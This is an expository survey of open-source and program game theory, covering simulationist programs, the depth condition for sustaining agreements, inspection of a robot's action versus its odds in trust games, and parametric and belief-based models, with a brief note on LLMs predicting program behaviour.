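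To see why this shrinks the requirements, suppose player 1 deviates with probability p and player 2 responds just often enough that player 1 breaks even. Player 2 must then be worse off than under the agreement, because the agreement is strictly Pareto optimal.

If the roles are reversed, player 2 deviates and player 1 responds by taking its action with probability p. This response more than cancels player 2's gain, so player 1 could deter player 2 with a probability below p. The argument fails with three players, because the loss might fall on someone who is neither the deviator nor the punisher.

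The result shows that the depth condition doesn't exclude these two-player agreements. It doesn't show that programs exist that can sustain them.

### The government and the citizens

The programs may also need a different distribution of depths from the one εGroundedπBots use. εGroundedπBots use a geometric distribution, in which the chance of reaching each time step is 1 − ε times the chance of reaching the previous one. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which no geometric distributions meet the depth condition, even if each player has a different ε, but other distributions do.

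A government chooses between liberal democracy and dictatorship, and 99 citizens each choose whether to pay or evade taxes. The government's payoffs are:

| | Nobody evades | Some evade | All 99 evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liberal democracy** | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| **Dictatorship** | 1 | 1 | −100 |

Each citizen's payoff depends only on that citizen's choice and the government's:

| | Citizen pays | Citizen evades |
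|---|---|---|
| **Liberal democracy** | 0 | 1 |
| **Dictatorship** | −0.1 | −10 |

The players want to agree on liberal democracy with everyone paying. This agreement makes two conflicting demands on geometric distributions.

First, the government has to deter even very rare evasion. Suppose a citizen evades only at great depths, with a small total probability p, and the government responds with dictatorship with probability q. The two events rarely coincide, so dictatorship usually happens when the citizen is paying, and it then lowers the citizen's payoff by just 0.1. To deter the evasion, q must therefore be at least about 10p. This means that at great depths, the government's program must be at least ten times as likely as any citizen's to simulate that far. With geometric distributions, this is possible only if the government's ε is smaller than every citizen's, which makes its program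 more likely than theirs to reach any given depth above 0.

Second, the citizens have to deter the government from being a dictatorship most of the time. Only evasion by all 99 citizens hurts a dictatorship. Suppose the government deviates from the last depth that it reaches with probability at least 0.93. Citizens are less likely than the government to reach the next depth, so each detects the deviation with probability below 0.93, and all 99 detect it together less than 0.08% of the time. Even if some citizens always evade when the government is a liberal democracy, the government gains about 0.15 or more on average.

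The following distributions avoid the conflict.

| Depth of simulation | Government | Each citizen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 99% |
| 2 or more | 19.8% | 1% |

Beyond depth 2, the chance of reaching each further depth falls by 1% per step for both. Four deviations show how this works:

- If the government is always a dictatorship, every citizen detects it and evades, and the government gets −100.
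- If the government is a dictatorship only at depth 1 or more, each citizen detects this 1% of the time. At least one of them evades 63% of the time, usually while the government is a liberal democracy, so the government gets about −4.8 on average.
- If a citizen always evades, the government responds with dictatorship about 20% of the time, and the citizen gets about −1.2.
- If a citizen evades only at depth 2 or more, the citizen gains 1 in at most 1% of cases but lives under a dictatorship in nearly 20%, and gets about −0.03.

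Later deviations are unprofitable too. As with the two-player result, this shows only that the agreement passes the test. Cooper and colleagues don't construct programs that sustain it.

### What nobody has proved

The exact set of payoffs that simulationist programs can sustain with private coins is unknown. The depth condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. It assumes that punishers know the exact odds, while real programs get only samples, and it covers only deviations that switch to one fixed strategy from some depth onwards.

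Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that might come close to the limit. It gives each player its own distribution over time steps and only runs programs at earlier steps than its own. To sample a program at a particular step, it changes the first random number so that the program runs at that step, and divides the remaining random numbers among the samples.

The program takes several samples at each step before some cutoff and one sample at each later step. A deviation that begins after the cutoff is meant to be rare, so the others can respond with whatever hurts the deviator most while everyone else keeps to the agreement, without estimating the odds precisely.

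The program must also avoid punishing another program for punishing a deviation. It therefore treats a simulated action as a deviation only if the agreed program would have chosen a different action after seeing the same simulations.

The sketch comes with a conjecture about a game in which players see a limited number of samples from earlier time steps. Its premise is that some payoffs arise in an equilibrium of that game. The published statement gives no conclusion, but the context suggests that simulationist programs should be able to sustain the same payoffs. How far these payoffs would fall short of the depth condition is a separate open question.

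It isn't known whether simulationist programs can always sustain the agreements that pass the depth test when there are two players. In the 2026 interview, Oesterheld lists this question and the general characterization as still open. The later work by Duclaux and colleagues focuses on programs that search for proofs and doesn't address either question.

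## Does it help to know another program's odds but not its next draw?

Programs that simulate one another see only samples of each other's behaviour. A player who could read the exact odds in another's program would know more, but might still be unable to commit to a response in advance. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study this situation in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. In their game, Bob sends a robot to act for him, and Alice can pay a fixed cost to inspect it before she chooses her own action.

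With action inspection, which the paper calls pure-strategy simulation, Alice learns exactly what the robot will do, including the result of any coin flip. With odds inspection, or mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only how likely each action is. Either way, she does whatever is best for her given what she has learned. If several actions are equally good for her, she picks the one Bob prefers.

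If the robot has a source of randomness that Alice can't predict, she can learn only its odds by inspecting it. As in rock-paper-scissors, a coin flip stays hidden from her if the robot makes it, but not if Bob makes it beforehand to choose between two robots, because she can inspect the one he chose.

### Inspecting the action

Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000 for an investment that will make a $40,000 profit. The robot can cooperate by splitting the profit or defect by stealing the loan. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

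| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without inspection, Bob's robot would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks out and both get 0.

Suppose Alice can inspect the action at a cost of 2. She can't inspect every time in equilibrium, because Bob would then always cooperate, so she would save the money by trusting blindly, and Bob would start to defect. Instead, both players randomize. Bob submits a defecting robot 2% of the time, and Alice inspects 80% of the time and otherwise trusts blindly.

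- Alice expects 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 100 = 17.6 from trusting blindly, and 0.98 × 20 − 2 = 17.6 from inspecting.
- Bob gets 20 from cooperating, and 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average from defecting.

Both do much better than if Alice walks out. In an earlier paper from 2023, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that action inspection helps both players in every such game in which both would be sure to gain if Bob could credibly commit to a definite action.

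### Inspecting only the odds

If the robot cooperates with probability c, Alice expects 20c − 100(1 − c) = 120c − 100 from trusting it.

Suppose Bob is about to submit a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice inspects this robot, she sees that it might defect, but she still trusts it because doing so gives her 18.8 on average and walking out gives her 0. Bob gains from the change, and the same reasoning lets him lower the rate further.

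| Robot's chance of cooperating | Alice's payoff from trusting | The same, less the cost of inspection | Bob's payoff if Alice trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

At 102/120, or 85%, Alice just recovers the cost of inspection. But Bob doesn't have to stop there, because Alice has already spent the money when she decides whether to trust. He can go down to 100/120, or about 83.3%, where trusting is no better for her than walking out. (The paper gives 83.5%.)

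Alice therefore expects to lose 2 whenever she inspects, because she finds either a robot that is barely worth trusting or a worse one, in which case she walks out. She has no reason to inspect, so the players are back in the original game, where she walks out.

This result doesn't depend on Alice breaking ties in Bob's favour. If she walked out at exactly 83.3%, Bob could offer slightly more. Making inspection cheaper doesn't help either, because even if it were free, Bob would offer 83.3% and Alice would get 0. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that Bob might subsidize inspection to win Alice's trust, but they doubt that this could bring the cost down to zero, because Alice would be tempted to inspect carelessly and keep some of the subsidy.

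Being able to inspect the odds also never removes an equilibrium of the original game. If Bob always submits the same robot, Alice can work out her best reply without inspecting it, even if that robot flips coins. Paying to inspect the odds can be worthwhile only if Bob randomizes over which robot he submits.

### A smaller amount of trust

Inspecting the robot's odds becomes useful if Alice can also trust Bob partially. For example, she might secretly register the business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks. Partial trust gives each player 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell whether Alice trusts it partially or fully.

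Alice now expects 120c − 100 from full trust and 35c − 25 from partial trust. Full trust is at least as good if c is at least 75/85, or about 88.2% (the paper gives 88.3%). At exactly 75/85, Alice expects about 5.9 from either option. If Bob chose a slightly lower c, Alice would respond to an inspection with partial trust, and Bob's expected payoff would fall from 29.4 to about 11.8. He therefore stops at 88.2%, which leaves Alice with some of the gains.

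If inspection costs 2, the formulas from Kovařík and colleagues give this equilibrium:

- Bob submits the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time.
- Alice inspects about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without inspecting. When she inspects, she fully trusts the 88.2% robot and walks out on the defector.

| What Alice can inspect | Is partial trust possible? | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
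|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes or no | 0 | 0 |
| The action | Yes or no | 17.6 | 20 |
| Only the odds | No | 0 | 0 |
| Only the odds | Yes | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Alice still gets far less by inspecting the odds than by inspecting the action. As the inspection cost approaches zero, her payoff rises to only 5.9 if she inspects the odds, but to 20 if she inspects the action.

### When inspecting the odds helps

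Kovařík and colleagues also look at more general games. They count inspection as helpful if, at any sufficiently low cost, it creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game.

Partial trust helps only because the robot can't distinguish it from full trust. If it could, Bob would submit a robot that always defects against partial trust and cooperates 83.3% of the time against full trust. Alice would again expect at most 0 before paying for inspection. Kovařík and colleagues prove that odds inspection never helps if Alice moves first and the robot sees her move before it acts. They assume only that the robot never chooses a reply when another would be better for both players. Bob can then make all but one of Alice's moves unattractive and ensure that the remaining one gives her no more than she could have secured without inspecting.

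If the robot can't see Alice's move, odds inspection can help in games with any number of trust levels. The theorem assumes that with more trust, both players gain more if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses more and Bob gains more if it defects. It also assumes that some level of partial trust gives Alice a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust does. In the example, this ratio is 10/25 for partial trust and 20/100 for full trust. If partial trust gave her 10 or −50 instead, it would be no better than flipping a coin between full trust and walking out, and Bob could lower the robot's odds of cooperating to 83.3% again.

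Bob must also get enough from cooperating under full trust. Otherwise, he may prefer a robot that cooperates just often enough to earn partial trust. In the example, that robot would cooperate 71.4% of the time and give Bob a payoff of 14.3, less than the 17.2 he gets in equilibrium.

Inspecting odds can also help players who need both to coordinate and to trust each other. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each go to place A, go to place B or stay at home. A player gets 1 for staying at home and 0 for going out without meeting the other. If they meet, they play a trust game. If Alice trusts and the robot cooperates, both get 20. If she trusts and it defects, she loses 99 and Bob gets 40. If she walks out, Bob loses 99 and she gets 10 at A or 9 at B.

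Without inspection, both stay at home, because Alice would walk out on Bob if they met. With inspection at a cost of 2, Bob can send his robot to A 78% of the time and to B 22% of the time. In each place, the robot cooperates just often enough for Alice to trust it. Alice almost always inspects to find out where the robot is going, and otherwise goes to A and trusts it. She expects about 7.8 and Bob about 21.7. (The published proof has Alice inspect only about half the time, but Bob would then never choose B. She has to inspect with probability 129/130.)

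The general theorem requires that the players prefer different meeting places and that Bob do badly enough when Alice walks out. Kovařík and colleagues point out that this kind of equilibrium is fragile. If Bob chose B too often, Alice would always inspect, so Bob would always choose B. She would then have nothing left to learn, and cooperation would collapse. In games that involve only coordination, such as the Battle of the Sexes, odds inspection can prevent the worst mismatches, but the players could do at least as well by agreeing on an action.

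Action inspection can be worse than odds inspection because it can reveal too much. Suppose Bob has to protect his profits with a randomly chosen password. If Alice can inspect his action, she learns the password and can steal the money, so Bob would rather not deal with her. Inspecting only the odds doesn't reveal the password. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to construct a game in which odds inspection helps both players but action inspection doesn't.

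Probably no simple test works for every game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether odds inspection helps is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. Their proof turns a network with two groups of members into a game. Without inspection, the players can get 1 each in equilibrium only if the network contains k members of one group who are each linked to the same k members of the other. Otherwise, they get at most 0. With inspection, they can always get 1 each, minus Alice's cost. Inspection therefore helps exactly when the network has no such set, and checking for one is known to be NP-hard.

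### Why Alice cannot hold out for full cooperation

In Tennenholtz's program game, players can enforce exact odds even though nobody sees the draws. Alice can see the odds too, but her inspection is useless in the basic trust game because she can't commit to a response, not because the draw is hidden.

A program can walk out on every robot except the agreed one, even if trusting another robot would give a higher payoff. But Alice decides only after inspecting the robot. Walking out on the 99% robot would lower her payoff by 18.8, so she trusts it, and Bob can predict this.

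Suppose Alice could commit to trusting an inspected robot only if it always cooperates, while remaining free to choose whether to inspect. If she inspects, a robot that cooperates with 99% probability is no better for Bob than one that always defects. If she trusts without inspecting, it earns him much less than the defector. Bob therefore chooses only between always cooperating and always defecting, and the players can reach the same equilibrium as with action inspection, with payoffs of 17.6 and 20.

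If Alice could also bind herself to inspect every time, Bob would always cooperate and she would get 18. Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from her commitment to reject robots that sometimes defect.

In Tennenholtz's game, reading the other program doesn't reduce a player's payoff, so both players can get the full 20. They can also agree that Bob's robot will cooperate less often. If they agree on 90%, for example, Alice gets 8 and Bob gets 28. Alice's program then walks out if Bob's robot cooperates only 89% of the time.

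In some games, Alice doesn't need to commit. The game in the NP-hardness proof contains trust games in which she gets 1 whether she walks out or trusts a robot that cooperates. Even a tiny chance of defection therefore makes her walk out, so Bob gains nothing by making defection rarer.

### Beliefs and parameters

Two models from 2026 differ in what players can see and where chance enters. In the model by Duclaux and colleagues, deterministic programs act on beliefs about each other. A program always forms the same belief about a given opposing program and always takes the same action on a given belief, so chance enters only if the players choose their programs at random.

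Duclaux and colleagues study a Prisoner's Dilemma with a library of eight programs. If the programs can identify each other exactly, then in one equilibrium each player submits an unconditional cooperator half the time and one of two other programs the rest of the time. A given pair of programs always produces the same outcome, but the players choose their programs at random, so mutual cooperation occurs with probability 11/18.

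Probabilities in these beliefs therefore mean something different from the odds Alice reads. If a belief gives an 85% chance that the opponent is a cooperative program, the remaining 15% is doubt about which program the opponent is, not the chance that a known program will defect.

In the experiments, a program cooperates if it believes the probability is at least α that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if it could identify it. The program follows this caution level, α, whatever the payoffs, so it has the kind of commitment Alice lacks. Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. When beliefs reflect how similarly programs behave, full cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.48 for α = 0.8. For α = 1, the programs must be able to identify each other exactly.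 In simulations where more successful programs spread, every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation, and none below it did.

These thresholds apply to one library of programs. They also depend on the outcomes of two of its pairings, which are tied to an open problem about proof length. If those pairings turn out the other way, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

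*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with lists of numbers, similar to the weights of a neural network. A fixed continuous function converts all the players' numbers into each player's odds. As in Tennenholtz's game, the odds can depend on what everyone submits, but the players' actions are drawn independently of one another.

In the simplest version, each player chooses one number. If player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, player 1 cooperates with probability σ(x + γy) and player 2 with probability σ(y + γx). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number.

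Suppose both players start at 0, where they cooperate half the time, and repeatedly adjust their numbers to increase their own payoffs. If one player raises their number slightly, the other's probability of cooperating rises γ times as much as their own. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a player's own cooperation lowers their payoff by 1 and the other's raises it by 3, so raising the number increases their payoff if γ is above 1/3. εGroundedFairBot has to meet almost the same condition, since it deters defection if it copies its opponent with probability at least 1/3. Todorov and colleagues derive a general formula for this threshold in symmetric games with two actions.

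A γ above the threshold initially moves the players towards cooperation but doesn't guarantee a cooperative equilibrium. Suppose the numbers can range from −5 to 5 and γ is 0.5. If both players choose 5, each cooperates more than 99.9% of the time and gets about 3. A player who switches to −5 cooperates only 8% of the time, but the other still cooperates 92% of the time, so the player who switched gets about 3.7. The curve is so flat where cooperation is nearly certain that even a large change in one player's number has little effect on the other's behaviour. With γ = 1, both players always have the same probability of cooperating, and choosing 5 is an equilibrium.

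Tennenholtz's players could prevent this deviation by writing a program that punishes any change, but here the fixed function limits how sharply a player can respond. In some experiments, Todorov and colleagues used a small neural network as the function and let it learn how strongly the players respond to each other. The players reached cooperation when this response started out strong enough, but didn't reliably do so when it started at zero.

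Kovařík et al. and Todorov et al. both assume that the odds can be known exactly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. They asked the models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The models were significantly less accurate for strategies that used randomness.

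Reading the programs more carefully can't remove all of this difference, because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got the correct answers by running them. A program that defects with probability 5% in each round cooperates for all ten rounds about 60% of the time, so a reader who knew those odds exactly and predicted full cooperation would still be wrong about 40% of the time.
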